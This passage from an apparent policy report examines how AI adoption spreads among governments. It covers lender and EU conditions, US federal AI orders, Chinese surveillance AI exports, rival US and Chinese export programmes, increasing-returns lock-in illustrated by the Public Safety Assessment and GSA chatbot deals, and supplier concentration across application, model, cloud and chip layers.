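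Coercion can reach a government through three channels. Lenders, donors and groups of states attach conditions to money or membership. Higher levels of government give orders to lower ones. Powerful states also help their companies sell abroad, using loans, diplomacy and control over scarce goods such as advanced chips. Export promotion is often ordinary salesmanship, and it amounts to coercion only when a government suffers consequences for refusing.

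### Why some scholars leave coercion out

Gilardi doubts that coercion counts as diffusion, and a loan condition illustrates why. If a development bank lends to ten countries on condition that each computerises its payroll, each has a reason to comply even if it doesn't know about the other nine loans. If the bank drops the condition, the spread will probably stop, whereas governments that copy one another can continue without anyone directing them.

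The distinction also affects measurement, since neighbours that borrow from the same bank can look as if they copied one another.

Scholars who include coercion can reply that pressure and copying are hard to separate in practice. A lender may push three governments into a reform that ten others then copy voluntarily. A powerful state may also be reacting to a rival, as the United States is when it promotes AI exports to stop customers from buying Chinese systems. Coercion matters for gradual disempowerment either way, because governments that depend on one funder or answer to one ministry could end up with the same system without copying one another.

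### Conditions on money and membership

The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) often ask for economic reforms in return for loans. Gilardi describes the research on whether this works as mixed. Sarah Brooks found no relationship between World Bank lending and pension reform in Latin America, the OECD and the post-communist countries. Weyland, who studied Latin American pensions, found that even weak countries that depended on the money departed from the Bank's advice on important points.

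A selection effect explains part of this, because lenders concentrate on the most reluctant governments, where success is least likely. Suppose ten willing governments each have an 80% chance of reforming without conditions. Another ten are reluctant, and the lender's conditions raise their chance from 20% to 40%. The conditions double the reluctant governments' chance of reforming, but a simple comparison of the two groups would suggest that conditions halve it, since on average eight governments would reform without conditions and four with them.

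Conditions can also look more effective than they are, because a government that already wants an unpopular reform can invite the IMF in and blame it for the result. Mukherjee and Singer argue that this works best in countries whose social policies can compensate the people the reform hurts.

The EU has had more success, because membership is a much larger reward than a loan. Mattli and Plümper estimated that the prospect of joining explained about 40% of the variation in the quality of regulation among countries moving away from communism. Other research suggests that conditions work better when the demands are clear, the reward is large and close, and compliance does a government little political harm at home. The EU's conditions became less effective after ten countries joined in 2004, although it applied them as consistently as before. The main reason was that meeting some demands, especially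 on minority rights, was politically damaging for governments in countries with ethnic conflicts, such as Serbia and Turkey.

By these standards, conditions about government software should be fairly easy to enforce. Buying a computer system seldom divides a country the way minority rights can, and a lender can easily check that a ministry has bought one. Checking whether officials use the system, or how much they rely on it, is much harder.

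Funders already attach digital conditions to large sums of money. When the EU created its pandemic recovery fund in 2021, it required each member state to devote at least 20% of its plan to the digital transition. It paid out the money as governments met agreed targets. A country could meet the 20% requirement with broadband, training and online forms, so the rule pushed governments to digitise without requiring them to use AI.

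A lender can also spread a decision system by funding the programme that uses it. The World Bank helps fund Takaful, a Jordanian cash-transfer programme that ranks poor households with an algorithm that uses 57 indicators, including water and electricity consumption. The case for such targeting is that a limited budget does more good if it goes to the poorest, but in 2023 Human Rights Watch objected that the indicators were too crude and excluded people in need. It also reported that the Bank was funding similar programmes in several other countries in the region. A government that needs the money has little reason to insist on another way of choosing recipients, and if the same lender's experts advise its neighbours, they may all end up with similar algorithms.

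### Orders to adopt AI

In April 2025 the White House budget office ordered federal agencies to speed up their use of AI. Its memorandum M-25-21 gave agencies 60 days to name a chief AI officer, and gave the largest ones 180 days to publish a strategy for removing obstacles to AI. It also gave agencies a year to introduce safeguards wherever AI is the main basis for a decision with serious effects on people's rights or safety, including testing before use, human oversight and a way to appeal. Agencies had to stop using any system that lacked these safeguards, unless their chief AI officer granted a waiver.

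A companion memorandum told agencies to favour American AI and to guard against dependence on a single vendor. In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan called for giving access to advanced language models to every federal employee whose work could benefit from them. A memorandum that December required agencies to write standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality into their contracts for language models.

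These orders push agencies to adopt AI but mostly leave them to decide how much to delegate. A department could comply by publishing a strategy and giving its staff a writing assistant. Kentucky's 2011 law addressed delegation instead, giving more weight to pretrial scores that its courts already had. The United Arab Emirates' target of moving half of government to AI agents covers both adoption and delegation.

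An order can also start a competition among the officials who receive it. In August 2025 China's State Council published an "AI Plus" plan with a target of more than 70% uptake of AI agents and AI-enabled devices by 2027 in six fields, including governance. Chinese local leaders compete for promotion, and some may try to beat the target or reach it early. A researcher would then see cities copying their rivals, even though Beijing had started the competition.

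Galton's problem is most severe here, because all the agencies that obey an order reflect a single decision. For the same reason, a single office can reverse the policy. The 2025 memoranda replaced those the Biden administration issued in 2024, and a later president can replace the 2025 memoranda. But reversing the order would not remove the software or bring back staff who had left.

### The trade in surveillance AI

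Researchers know most about exports of facial recognition and related surveillance systems. Beraja, Kao and colleagues built a database of international deals from 2008 to 2021 to study who sells, who buys and when (*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, 2025 version).

They started with the 1,300 sources behind a 2019 report by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, on AI surveillance. Software picked out the exporting and importing countries, the company and the year, and research assistants checked the results. Only 313 sources described a deal. The researchers then searched the websites and press coverage of every company in the report, which added 15,351 sources and brought the total to 1,377 deals. Finally, they repeated the search for 2,878 surveillance AI companies listed in a financial database, in case the Carnegie report had concentrated on notorious ones.

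The result was 1,636 deals between 36 exporting and 136 importing countries. China had 250 export deals and the United States 215. Most of the analysis covers the 100 largest economies, of which China sold to 83 and the United States to 57.

China exports large amounts of many goods, so counting its surveillance AI deals can't show whether that trade is unusual. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared surveillance AI with 16 categories of goods associated with other frontier technologies, such as robotics and genomics. For each pair of countries, they recorded whether any trade took place in each category.

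Suppose China sold robots to 90% of mature democracies and 90% of other countries, but surveillance AI to 50% of mature democracies and 72% of other countries. The gap between the two groups would be zero for robots and 22 percentage points for surveillance AI, an extra gap of 22 points. Each estimate in the table is an extra gap of this kind, after controlling for countries' wealth and the distance between them. "Less democratic" covers autocracies and weak democracies, which score below 7 on Polity, a democracy scale from −10 to 10.

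| Comparison | Extra gap for surveillance AI (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| China against all other exporters | 47.4 | 3.0 |
| China against the United States | 17.2 | 4.3 |
| Less democratic importers against mature democracies, all exporters | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| The same, China's exports only | 22.2 | 10.3 |
| The same, US exports only | −1.5 | 7.7 |

The first estimate makes China's lead look larger than it is, because only 33 of the 100 countries exported any surveillance AI. The comparison with the United States is more informative and shows a smaller but still clear Chinese advantage.

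China's bias towards less democratic buyers is also less certain than its advantage as an exporter. The 22-point estimate is just over twice its standard error, and it narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance when the researchers control for countries' legal systems and religions. China also sold to mature democracies, which made an average of 1.6 deals with Chinese suppliers and 2.4 with American ones. Less democratic countries averaged 2.2 deals with Chinese suppliers and 0.8 with American ones. Mature democracies imported more surveillance AI overall, averaging 18.2 deals each, compared with 8.5 for less democratic countries.

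American companies' own restrictions could have left less democratic buyers to Chinese competitors. Of the 23 American companies in the data, IBM, Microsoft and Google had announced bans on some or all of these sales, the first in 2018. But in deals before 2018, China's bias was still about 17 points, though not quite statistically significant, and American exports leaned more strongly towards mature democracies than over the whole period.

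### Did China push, or did buyers pull?

If China were using exports to impose a model of government, countries that receive more Chinese money should get more deals. Beraja and colleagues found little sign of this. A country that received one standard deviation more Chinese aid had an extra gap of only 0.4 points, though the standard error of 4.9 leaves room for a moderate effect in either direction. The estimate for China's direct financing alone was 3.6 points and close to statistically significant, so loans may matter more than aid in general.

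Unrest at home was a better predictor. The study measured it using a database of over 18 million news events, including protests, threats and violence. When unrest in a less democratic country was one standard deviation higher, the country was about 7 percentage points more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in the same year, or between 9 and 10 points after allowing for each country's own trend. The higher estimates are about twice their standard errors, so they are only just statistically significant. Imports did not rise before the unrest. Mature democracies showed no such pattern. Imports of Chinese weapons also rose with unrest, but imports of American surveillance AI and other Chinese frontier technologies did not.

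This timing suggests that governments bought the systems because they wanted them. A government that has just faced protests has its own reason to buy cameras, even without pressure from Beijing. Chinese subsidies may still have made the purchases easier, but the researchers could not test this. They also did not test whether the buyers copied one another.

Less democratic countries that bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest also saw the quality of their elections decline. An increase of one standard deviation in these purchases was associated with a fall of 0.56 on an index of election quality, whose standard deviation across countries is about 0.7. Purchases from American companies were associated with a similar fall, though the estimate was less precise. Beraja and colleagues suggest that a regime's decision to tighten control may explain both the purchases and the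 decline, and they don't conclude that the surveillance AI caused the decline.

Their figures on later transitions to democracy are more striking but are based on very few cases. Of the 21 countries that bought the most during unrest, one later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought the least. If those six transitions had been distributed at random among the 44 countries, the heaviest buyers would have had one or none about 11% of the time.

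The data have other weaknesses. Many of the deals come from company announcements, which can describe projects that were never finished and may leave out embarrassing sales. In case American companies were more discreet, the researchers also compared China with the rest of the world excluding the United States, and found similar results. They knew the value of only about 5% of the deals, so a single airport gate might count as much as a national camera network.

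Some of the buyers were private companies. Beraja and colleagues argue that many of these were government subcontractors, and their main results held for "smart city" systems, which governments usually buy for themselves. Even when the buyer is a government, a purchase doesn't show how it used the system, since the same cameras can find a lost child or identify protesters. The database includes a German company's security equipment for the bridge between Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao, and Israeli software that helped Brazil's police seize drug smugglers' assets.

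The study also ends before governments began to buy generative AI and agents. A facial recognition system is usually at the lowest level of the delegation scale, because it suggests a match and an officer decides what to do. It can still reduce people's influence over their government if they stop protesting for fear that the police will identify them.

### American and Chinese export programmes

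The United States now promotes its AI to foreign governments as a package. In April 2026 the Commerce Department invited companies to form consortia that could supply all five layers of an AI system: hardware, data, models, security and applications. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) lists government administration, law and defence among the possible applications. A package's hardware must normally have at least 51% American content, and consortium members may not come from China or other "countries of concern". Foreign companies can supply the main hardware or the models only in exceptional cases, and only for their home country.

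American diplomats present the chosen packages to foreign buyers. The consortia can get faster reviews of export licences and referrals for federal financing, though the programme guarantees neither a licence nor a loan. Applicants have a stronger case if they target countries that are choosing between American and rival technology. In an International Trade Administration press release, an under secretary of commerce said the programme would help ensure that the next generation of AI infrastructure was "built on American technology, standards, and values".

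In March, Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) reported that delays and confusion had affected the programme's rollout. By July, companies had submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). The Commerce Department named the first 33 consortia on 16 November. One of them, led by the software company Salesforce, offers AI agents that run on American cloud infrastructure, and Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, also reports that from 30 November companies could apply for help with single deals, without offering a full package. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the US government's current name for AI.

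Choosing 33 consortia doesn't mean that any foreign government has bought from them, so it is too early to say whether the programme will change what governments use or mostly help companies with sales they would have made anyway. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) expected it mostly to support existing sales prospects unless the administration chose its target countries more carefully. They also warned that a visible American government role could put buyers off in many countries.

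China combines state finance with diplomacy. Ecuador's national network of emergency and surveillance cameras, ECU-911, is an example of the older projects. From 2011, Chinese companies including Huawei supplied the equipment, and Chinese loans paid for much of it. China has since built a diplomatic framework around AI, proposing a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025 and presenting its AI initiatives as open to all. Chinese companies also release many of the best open-weight models, which ministries in other countries can use without a deal between governments.

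### When an offer becomes pressure

An offer gives a government a new option without changing its existing ones, while pressure makes refusal worse for it. Suppose a government values a Chinese system for its tax office at 5 and an American one at 4. If Washington adds cheap finance worth 2, the American system is worth 6, so the government switches and gains 1. If Washington instead threatens to block chips that the country needs, a loss worth 3, the value of choosing the Chinese system falls to 2. The government again switches, but it ends up 1 worse off than before the threat. A list of the American system's customers would include the country in both cases.

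By this test, the American export packages are an offer, because a government can ignore them without penalty. Two other American policies come closer to pressure.

Export control is one source of pressure. A rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), published in November, requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status under American export controls. The rule is meant to keep computing power from Chinese companies and others that Washington considers a risk, not to make governments automate their work. But if a Brazilian ministry wants AI computing power inside the country, an American cloud company can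 now import the chips more easily than a Brazilian one can.

The other pressure is a demand for loyalty. In 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a coalition to secure supplies of chips, critical minerals and AI models. In August 2026, *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on a draft letter warning 35 countries that they could not belong to both the American and the Chinese groups. *US AI take-sides push risks tech split, seen as futile gamble* (Qi and Yin, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, called the demand coercive. China has an interest in describing it that way, but the demand does meet the test for coercion if a country would lose benefits it already has as a member.

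Kazakhstan joined both groups. In *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, published in October by the British defence think tank RUSI, Assel Bitabar writes that the country needs technology from both powers and wants a say in the rules. It is the only country in both groups, and has reportedly come under pressure to choose, according to *Pax Silica или WAICO* by Радио Азаттык, Radio Free Europe's Kazakh service. One country is weak evidence, but it shows that a government that both powers want as a partner can resist pressure to choose between them, at least for a while.

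Chip deals are harder to classify. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (23 November 2026) states that Qatar could receive up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, with up to 100,000 for its national AI company and up to 200,000 for data centres that American companies run in Qatar. The deal includes security requirements on access and customers, and American officials will monitor compliance. This is a generous offer with conditions if Qatar would otherwise have had no chips, but if Qatar would otherwise have bought them freely, Washington is restricting the trade and then setting conditions for an exception. Which description fits depends on whether a country should expect to be able to buy chips, and the two governments may not agree on that.

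Almost all of this pressure concerns whose AI a government buys rather than how much it lets the AI decide. The same Qatari data centre can run either a translation service or a system that rules on visas. American and Chinese export policy therefore affects consolidation more directly than delegation, although cheap and plentiful AI makes delegation easier.

A free offer can also turn into pressure later. Once a tax office has moved its records and trained its staff on one country's system, that country's next request is harder to refuse than its first. Winter-Levy and Tawil advise Washington to favour uses "sticky enough" that the cost of switching gives American AI a lasting foothold. They also want American companies to compete for each deal, so that buyers need not fear depending on a single vendor. That competition would let a ministry change companies, but the ministry could still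 find it hard to stop buying American.

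## How separate adoptions can lead to a few shared suppliers

Governments can end up with the same supplier even when no powerful state pushes them towards it. Suppose 20 counties each decide to use software to sort benefit claims. Most will buy a product rather than hire programmers to build their own system, and the choices of earlier customers make some products cheaper or easier to buy than others.

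### From copying a policy to buying a product

A government that copies a neighbour's entire approach will often get the same vendor. One that copies only a principle, such as using AI to speed up permits, still has to choose the software, but it also has reasons to follow earlier buyers.

Many governments can't easily judge AI products themselves. Open Contracting Partnership's *Governments risk "expensive failures" without smarter AI procurement, new report warns* describes agencies that buy ready-made AI tools without the expertise to check vendors' claims or prices. The easiest check is to call an existing customer, which puts new vendors at a disadvantage because they have none.

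Tenders also take months, so small governments often order through a contract that a larger government has already negotiated. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the US federal government, says it has opened its latest ChatGPT agreement to state, local and tribal governments. A town can order through that agreement without comparing suppliers.

A popular product is also easier to run. Its vendor can afford trainers and a help desk, and new staff may have used it in their last job. If neighbouring agencies exchange records, using software that reads the same format saves them work. *Path Dependence* gives the example of track gauge, which is more valuable to a railway when more connecting lines use it.

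Finally, software costs a lot to build and little to copy. If a benefits model costs €10 million to develop and test, and each customer costs another €100,000 to serve, a government that builds its own pays €10.1 million. If 50 governments share one model, each pays €300,000, so a government would need a strong reason to build its own.

### Arthur's model of increasing returns

A product has increasing returns when it becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) models two such technologies. Some buyers naturally prefer one technology and some the other, and they arrive in random order.

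Suppose half of all ministries value supplier A's software at 10 and supplier B's at 8, and the other half have the opposite preference. Each existing customer adds 0.5 to a product's value. While neither supplier leads by more than four customers, each ministry buys the product it naturally prefers. Once A is five ahead, its lead is worth 2.5, which outweighs a preference of 2 for B, and every ministry from then on buys A. On average, it takes 25 purchases for one supplier to gain a five-customer lead, and which supplier does so depends on the chance order in which ministries buy.

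*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* explains that Arthur proved one technology must eventually take over the market whenever returns are increasing. Arthur calls this lock-in, meaning lock-in of the whole market, not of a single government. Arthur also found that buyers' expectations can strengthen this tendency. A ministry that expects others to choose a technology has a reason to choose it now.

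A simpler formula helps to separate weak increasing returns from strong ones. If A has a customers and B has b, the chance that the next buyer picks A is

a^g / (a^g + b^g)

The exponent g measures how strongly buyers follow earlier buyers. If g is 2, and supplier A has six customers and supplier B has four, the chance that the next buyer chooses A is 6² / (6² + 4²), or about 0.69.

| g | Chance that the next buyer picks A | What happens in the long run |
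|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | The suppliers' shares approach half each |
| 1 | 0.60 | The shares settle at a level that depends on chance |
| 2 | 0.69 | One supplier gets almost all later buyers |

When g is below 1, the next buyer's chance of picking A is lower than A's current 60% share, so the lead shrinks. When g is 1, A's expected share stays at 60%, but early luck can push the actual share well above or below that, and it then hardly moves. When g is above 1, any lead tends to grow until the other supplier stops winning customers. If g is 2 and A starts with six customers to the other supplier's four, the chance that A ends up winning all the new customers is about seven in eight.

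The product that wins is not necessarily the better one. W. Brian Arthur of the Santa Fe Institute describes how a company that gets ahead by chance can go on to dominate. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that this often leaves buyers with a much worse product, because anyone who owns a much better one has a reason to pay people to switch. The history of pretrial risk assessment tools supports part of their argument, since a foundation with a new tool did pay many of its users' costs.

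### Measuring concentration

The Herfindahl index, the usual measure of market concentration, is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares. Shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 give 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100, or 3,000. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal suppliers score 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal suppliers that would produce the same score, so a market at 3,000 is about as concentrated as one with three and a third equal suppliers. Under guidelines they issued in 2023, American antitrust agencies consider a market above 1,800 highly concentrated.

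### The Public Safety Assessment

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is the most widely used pretrial risk assessment tool in the United States. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, now called Arnold Ventures, created it using 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions. It uses only a defendant's age, current charge and criminal history. Very few counties could have collected that many cases themselves, and the foundation could let another county use the tool at almost no extra cost.

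Kentucky replaced its own tool with the PSA in 2013. In 2015 Arnold Ventures announced that 21 more jurisdictions would adopt it, bringing the total to 29. These included all of Arizona, Kentucky and New Jersey, and the cities of Chicago, Phoenix and Charlotte. Arnold Ventures said that only about 10% of courts were using any such tool at the time, and it planned to offer the PSA free to every interested city, county and state.

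By about 2020 the PSA was much more widely used than the other national tools, according to Mapping Pretrial Injustice, a database that two campaign groups compiled from public records and interviews.

| Tool | Where it was in use | People living there |
|---|---|---|
| PSA | 5 states and 59 counties | 56.3 million |
| ORAS-PAT, from Ohio | 5 states and 48 counties | 31.4 million |
| VPRAI, from Virginia | 43 counties | 19.9 million |
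| VPRAI-R, a revision of the Virginia tool | 1 state and 16 counties | 14.3 million |
| COMPAS, a commercial tool | 11 counties | 4.3 million |

The PSA's share of the people in this table is 45%, and the table's Herfindahl index is almost exactly 3,000, or about 3,350 if the two Virginia versions are counted as one tool. But the table leaves out every tool that a state or county built for itself. The campaigners estimated that over 60% of Americans, nearly 200 million people, lived in a place that used some tool. The PSA's share of that larger group is about 29%, and the index falls to somewhat over 1,200.

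The campaigners then saw the PSA replace some of its rivals. Sarika Ram reported in 2021 that at least ten jurisdictions had switched to it from other tools since February 2020. Another five had chosen it as their first tool, and three were piloting it for research.

Officials gave practical reasons for switching to the PSA. Arnold Ventures provided free technical support. The PSA also needs no interviews, whereas the Ohio and Virginia tools require staff to ask defendants about things such as work, housing and drug use. Sacramento County's probation department cited the large number of cases it handles each day. In Sutter County, dropping the interview meant that probation officers didn't have to enter the jail during the Covid-19 pandemic. Harris County in Texas, which had switched earlier, had been able to assess only 80% of defendants with an interview-based tool, compared with all of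 them with the PSA.

Some also thought the PSA was fairer. An official in Santa Clara County, which was giving up a tool it had developed, called the PSA the most neutral of all tools because age was the only demographic fact it used. Ram disputes this because criminal records, which the PSA also uses, partly reflect where police choose to make arrests.

The count of ten switches needs some caution because it comes from Movement Alliance Project, which campaigns against all such tools and presents the PSA's growth as a cause for alarm. The named counties and their stated reasons make the switches credible, but the group did not publish a matching count of places that dropped the PSA or chose a rival. Without that count, readers cannot work out what share of new buyers chose the PSA, or whether g was above 1.

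Arthur's model explains only part of this history, because an early lead did not decide the outcome. Virginia had the first statewide tool, but the PSA overtook older tools because it was cheaper to run and a wealthy foundation paid for training and support. That is roughly what Liebowitz and Margolis would expect, except that the counties had little evidence that the PSA worked better and could compare prices much more easily than results. The Appeal's *New Data Suggests Risk Assessment Tools Have Little Impact on Pretrial Incarceration* reports that about two-thirds of the jurisdictions the campaigners interviewed said they did not track how their tool affected the number of people in jail.

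Even with free support, some counties found the tool easier to adopt than others. For *Jurisdictional resource factors influencing adoption and implementation of the public safety assessment*, Grodensky, Comfort and colleagues (2025) interviewed officials and community members in seven counties. Counties that already had a pretrial services programme were generally more likely to adopt the PSA and met fewer obstacles with staff and data.

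Many other tools survived. Mapping Pretrial Injustice found 11 states with tools of their own, four of which used them statewide, and 49 counties in 22 states with local or county-specific tools. Johnson, Douglas and Saline counties in Kansas each built one. A South Carolina county and a Louisiana parish still used the tool that Kentucky had abandoned. In Ohio, a task force advised Cuyahoga County's main trial court to switch to the PSA in 2018, but three years later the court still used the Ohio tool and had no plans to change. The difficulty of switching helped small suppliers keep their customers here, just as it helps dominant ones.

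Counties that share the PSA also don't necessarily treat defendants alike. Scoring has consolidated more than the decisions based on it, because each county decides what a given score should lead to, such as release, regular meetings or an ankle monitor.

### One-dollar chatbots

The federal government's deals for general-purpose AI also began with prices close to zero. In August 2025 GSA announced that each agency could have ChatGPT for $1 (GSA, 2025). It later offered Google's Gemini for 47 cents and xAI's Grok for 42 cents. Some agencies could have Microsoft's Copilot free for up to a year, according to Quartz's *Microsoft joins Google in offering billions in cloud discounts*. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* reported that by May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders for AI through GSA's purchasing programme, OneGov, making the tools available to about 3.4 million people.

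*Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that in some cases companies had introduced AI to agencies that had no specific requirement for it. The four agencies it examined closely were not systematically recording what they learned from their purchases. The next agency to buy AI would therefore know which suppliers the others had chosen but little about how the purchases had gone, and these are the conditions for an information cascade.

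Jessica Tillipman, a procurement lawyer at George Washington University, told FedScoop that the cheap offers were already tying agencies to a product by habit, even if not technically. Staff build up projects, prompts and routines in a product, and most would rather stay with it than move them. Tillipman warned that agencies would lose their bargaining power at the first renewal.

There is a precedent in cybersecurity. After a series of foreign cyberattacks in the early 2020s, Microsoft offered federal agencies free security upgrades. ProPublica found that agencies that installed them were effectively locked in, because switching to a competitor after the free period would have been cumbersome and costly. Microsoft said its only aim was to meet an urgent government request for better security.

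OpenAI's renewal was milder than this precedent suggests. From October 2026 until the end of 2028, agencies pay half price for what they use, with no platform fee or minimum order, so an agency that prefers a competitor can use less ChatGPT. The bill can still grow quickly. A department of 10,000 people that had paid $1 would owe $1.2 million a year if each person's use cost it $10 a month. FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* reports OpenAI's claim that the new deal extends access to about 23 million people across all levels of government. It also notes that GSA had not yet announced renewals for Gemini or Claude.

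OneGov could make the market more or less concentrated. It gives federal employees a choice of several chatbots, more than many would get from their own department. But it also favours companies that can afford to charge almost nothing for a year, which a small developer of benefits software can't do. Long state contracts could preserve whatever market results. The Federation of American Scientists analysed thousands of AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah and found that some ran for a decade or more.

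### Agreements with whole countries

AI companies also sell to national governments directly. In May 2025, OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, which offers governments help with data centres and local versions of ChatGPT. Estonia had already agreed to give ChatGPT to secondary school students. Anthropic and Iceland's education ministry arranged a trial of Claude for teachers. These agreements vary widely, and some are only statements of intent. Britain signed non-binding memoranda with both companies in 2025, so such agreements don't have to be exclusive.

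The Philippines went further in June 2026, when its information technology department expanded a partnership with Google. The department plans to give Google's AI assistant to more than 50,000 public servants at first and to over 200,000 within 18 months, roughly a tenth of the government's workforce, according to Google Cloud (2026). A building official could ask the assistant for all pending permit applications in one neighbourhood and get them from several databases at once. The department also wants AI agents to answer citizens' questions in local languages. GovInsider's *Philippines' DICT to integrate AI agents in the government's digital platforms* reports that these agents would work inside the government's main phone app and its digital ID system.

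The agreement covers an unusually wide range of government technology. Fifty-six agencies had joined a shared cyber defence system that runs on Google's software, and Google is also extending an undersea cable to the country. Public servants get the assistant through the government's online marketplace for cloud and AI services, which also runs on Google Cloud. Nothing in the announcement suggests that the marketplace favours Google's products, and the assistant also connects to Microsoft's office software. But each extra connection to Google's systems is one more that a later government would have to replace if it changed supplier.

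TechNode Global reports that Google had already worked with the Philippine departments of education, health and the environment, and this work may have helped it win this deal. Most of the uses in the announcement are on the lowest step of the delegation scale, since the software finds, drafts and explains while officials decide. The 200,000 users are planned, and Google has an interest in making that number sound certain.

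### The missing market shares

Nobody appears to publish reliable figures for suppliers' shares of government AI, worldwide or for any large country. Any Herfindahl index for the whole market would therefore be a guess.

The closest substitute is the US government's inventory of its own AI, which leaves out the military and intelligence agencies. It listed 3,611 uses for 2025. Of these, 102 ran on a version of Microsoft's Copilot and 25 on Claude, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). That makes Microsoft prominent, but Copilot still accounts for under 3% of the listed uses. The inventory also counts an assistant for 50,000 people as one use, the same as a script that one analyst runs. Many entries don't name a supplier. Of the 445 systems that agencies consider high-impact, only 115 have anything in the vendor field, according to AI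 Analytics' *The vendor field, exactly as agencies reported it*, and some of those contain only a phrase such as "Not available".

Spending data has a different bias, toward defense. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, examined 1,743 federal contracts that took effect between September 2023 and March 2026 and mentioned AI in their descriptions. A few large vendors held much of the value, but 87% of the firms had only one or two contracts. Denford and colleagues regard so many small suppliers as a sign of a healthy market. However, the Defense Department accounted for almost 99% of the contracts' potential value, so we can learn very little from the totals about who supplies benefits offices or courts.

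Contract records can also fail to show whose AI an agency is using. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) mentions press reports that the Defense Department used Claude through a contract with Palantir, a data analysis company. A table of contract values would attribute that use to Palantir. Brookings also found that contractors had helped develop 72% of the fully deployed systems for which agencies gave this information. So agencies that buy from different contractors may be using the same model without knowing it.

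### Ways out of dependence

Open-weight models remove most of the fixed cost that favours a shared supplier, because the developer has already paid for training and anyone may run a copy. A ministry still needs computers and staff to maintain the system, but if it has them, the developer can't raise the price or withdraw the copy. Running separate copies doesn't guarantee variety, though, because ministries that use the same model share its faults.

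National models give a government more say over languages and training data. Examples include Spain's ALIA and Apertus, which Switzerland's public universities released in 2025. But keeping such models fully independent of foreign ones has proved hard. Singapore's public research programme built SEA-LION for the languages of Southeast Asia, and based some later versions on models from Meta, Google and the Chinese company Alibaba. Training on top of a foreign model costs far less than training one from scratch, so the fixed cost of building a model can still leave a country dependent on a foreign supplier.

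In 2026, American policy gave other governments a new reason to want such alternatives. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Claude models over cybersecurity concerns, and Anthropic said this forced it to withdraw the models from all users. The restrictions lasted until the end of the month, according to the Associated Press's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

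Buying from several suppliers is a cheaper way to guard against losing one. The Pentagon had contracts with OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic, but Anthropic was the first of them cleared for classified systems, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026). Having four suppliers offers less protection if only one can do the most sensitive work.

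A political dispute soon tested how easily agencies could change supplier. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and on 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. The State Department moved its internal chatbot, StateChat, from Claude to an OpenAI model within weeks. Defense One (2026) reported that employees who had built custom tools on Claude had until 6 March, a week after the order, to move them. Other agencies, including the Treasury and NASA, also stopped using Anthropic's technology or planned to.

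So an agency can quickly replace the model behind a general chatbot if it has to, which is good evidence against strong lock-in for such chatbots. State's replacement was an older model, though, and Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026) reported that the chatbot's information now stopped at May 2024. Replacing Claude was harder where it was part of a larger system. PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* reported that the president gave the Pentagon six months to stop using the technology because it was already embedded in military platforms.

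A presidential order also overrides agencies' usual reluctance to switch suppliers. In August a federal judge ruled the government-wide ban on Anthropic unlawful (FedScoop, *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*, 2026). In September Anthropic lost its legal challenge to the Pentagon's "supply-chain risk" designation (Defense One, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, 2026). Agencies that have moved their work to another company's model may be reluctant to move it back, whatever the courts decide.

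### Where the concentration lies

A government decision system has at least four layers. An application, such as a program for sorting benefit claims, uses a model. The model runs in a data centre, often owned by a cloud company, and the data centre uses specialised chips. The same purchases can look competitive at one layer and highly concentrated at another, as in this imaginary example of ten governments.

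| Layer | How the ten governments divide among suppliers | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|
| Application | One each with ten suppliers | 1,000 |
| Model | 5, 3 and 2 | 3,800 |
| Cloud | 7 and 3 | 5,800 |
| Chips | All ten with one supplier | 10,000 |

The real market seems to have roughly this shape, although the figures for clouds and chips cover all customers, not just governments. Many firms supply applications, as the federal contracts show. The same few model developers recur in the big government deals, and there are fewer developers than products because Microsoft's Copilot has relied mainly on OpenAI's models. In 2025 Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held just over 60% of the world cloud infrastructure market. Most estimates that year put Nvidia's share of sales of AI chips for data centres at 80% or more, which alone implies an index of at least 6,400. Google runs Gemini largely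 on chips it designs itself, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the most advanced chips for both Google and Nvidia.

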